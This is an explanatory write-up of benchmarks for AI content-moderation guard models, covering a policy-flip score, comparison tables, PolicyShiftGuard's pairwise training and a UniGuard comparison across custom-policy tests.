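The labels come from rules instead of judgements about safety. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows swimwear or a clear face, and the majority decided each answer. A program then applied the policy to those answers to produce the label. People who saw the images and policies but not the models' answers agreed with the labels about 89% of the time.

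The benchmark's paired score, the policy-flip score, uses pairs in which the image and the risk category are the same but the correct answers differ. A pair counts only if both verdicts are right. The score for each image and category is the share of correct pairs, and the final score is the average:

$$\text{flip score} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both verdicts right}}{\text{all pairs in } g}$$

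$G$ is the set of combinations of image and category that contain at least one such pair.

Take a photo of an adult in a bikini that violates nothing in the other six categories. Under four of the benchmark's nudity policies, a social network, a lingerie shop and a creative community allow the photo, while a family site blocks it. This gives three pairs, each made up of the family site and one of the others:

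| Model's verdicts | Correct verdicts | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the photo everywhere | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Blocks the photo everywhere | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Blocks it on the family site and in the creative community | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Blocks it only on the family site | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

The first and third models have the same accuracy, but only the third changed its verdict in response to the policy. A model that ignores the policy always has a flip score of 0.

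### Guard models against general models

Song and colleagues trained their own guard model, PolicyShiftGuard, on 16 of the policies and kept the other 12 for testing. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | F1, first 16 policies | Flip score, first 16 | F1, other 12 policies | Flip score, other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 29.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 26.8 | 4.8 | 45.4 | 4.3 |
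| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 61.5 | 10.8 | 54.2 | 10.2 |
| Piao and colleagues' model, 7B | 62.5 | 6.3 | 39.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.7 | 32.1 | 37.1 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

The older guard models rarely changed their verdicts correctly. GuardReasoner-VL-7B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on the first 16 policies, but its flip score was a quarter of GPT-5.4's. Piao and colleagues built their model to adapt to new policies, but it did no better on flips overall than the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

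PolicyShiftGuard-7B did much better, including on the 12 policies it had not trained on, where it had the highest flip score. But its accuracy fell from 86.3% on the other 16 policies to 69.9% on these 12. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 70.1% to 78.3% and GPT-5.4 from 66.6% to 68.9%, so the 12 policies aren't generally harder. These general models serve as a control, as the base models did in the Bloomberg comparison with guard models, and their results indicate that PolicyShiftGuard loses accuracy because the policies are new to it.

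The held-out policies also belong to the same seven risk categories as the training policies. Most of the test therefore involves changes to where the line is drawn within a known category, and few of the harms are entirely new.

### A rule that reverses the usual answer

PolicyShiftGuard's worst result came from a held-out privacy policy for a page where customers upload documents to prove their identity. The policy allows only images that contain an identity document or a bank card, so it blocks selfies, landscapes and photos of food. One training policy, for a social network, does nearly the opposite, blocking identity cards and allowing selfies.

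The accuracy on privacy images was:

| Model | Two training policies | Held-out identity-check policy |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 90.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.7% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.7% | 92.0% |

The correct answer under the identity-check policy seems to have been "block" for every test image. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that never correctly flagged anything on the 12 held-out policies, scored 0% here, which would be very unlikely if any of the images were allowed. So PolicyShiftGuard-7B wrongly allowed about 85% of the ordinary photos that the policy forbids.

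This is a domain rule, because a holiday photo on an identity-check page is harmless but useless to the business. PolicyShiftGuard mostly failed on this rule, even though it had been trained on many policies and on pairs with opposite answers. Gemini scored 92.0%, so the policy text was clear enough to follow.

The failure also doesn't affect PolicyShiftGuard's flip score of 70.4 on held-out policies. If the correct answer is always "block", these images form no pairs with different answers, so the score leaves out the policy PolicyShiftGuard handled worst.

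### Training on pairs with opposite answers

PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning with the order and labels of the policies shuffled. The second uses 1,908 pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. These pairs involve 14 extra policies that aren't in the test. The training penalises the model if its score for "unsafe" isn't sufficiently higher under the blocking policy:

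$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (s_{\text{block}} - s_{\text{allow}})\big)$$

Here $m$ is the required gap. If $m$ is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to 0 once the gap reaches 1. If a model ignores the policy, the image gets the same score both times and the penalty is always $m$.

The second stage raised the 7B model's flip score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered its score on the training policies from 83.1 to 73.8. Average F1 rose from 72.9 after the first stage to 76.9 after the second, but fell to 59.2 when the model was trained on the same extra data without the penalty.

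Shuffling raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its flip score on held-out policies by 9.7. It can therefore improve ordinary scores without making a model more responsive to a new policy, which is relevant to the first Llama Guard because Meta also shuffled its categories. Versions that wrote out their reasoning first did worse here, with an average F1 of 64.6 for the 7B model.

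### Guard models on each other's policies

Text guard models that accept custom policies can also struggle with policies from another source. *UniGuard* compares several models on two tests that supply a policy. PolicyGuardBench concerns policy violations by AI agents, and DynaBench is the test set of custom rules that Hoover and colleagues made for DynaGuard. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
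|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard-4B had the best score on PolicyGuardBench, which was built by the same team. DynaGuard-4B beat it on DynaBench but scored 28 points lower on PolicyGuardBench, so training on thousands of written policies evidently didn't prepare DynaGuard equally well for every kind of policy. GPT-5.2 did well on both tests.

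UniGuard 0.6B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard 0.6B. Its training data contains 1,000 cases, each in up to five formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. The training makes the model represent the same case similarly in every format. This is almost the reverse of Song and colleagues' method, which trains a model to change its verdict when the policy changes.

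UniGuard nevertheless scored 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, 60.5 points higher than Qwen3Guard. Much of Qwen3Guard's failure there was therefore probably due to the input format, and a large gain on a test with new policies doesn't necessarily mean that a model reads them better. UniGuard's score isn't strong evidence of policy reading either, since flagging every case would score slightly higher if half the cases were violations.

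The UniGuard team also tried adding examples with explicit policies to the training data, which mainly improved the score on PolicyGuardBench. If the extra examples had taught the model to apply written rules in general, its score on DynaBench should have improved too, since DynaBench also supplies a policy with every conversation. The team don't claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new policies.
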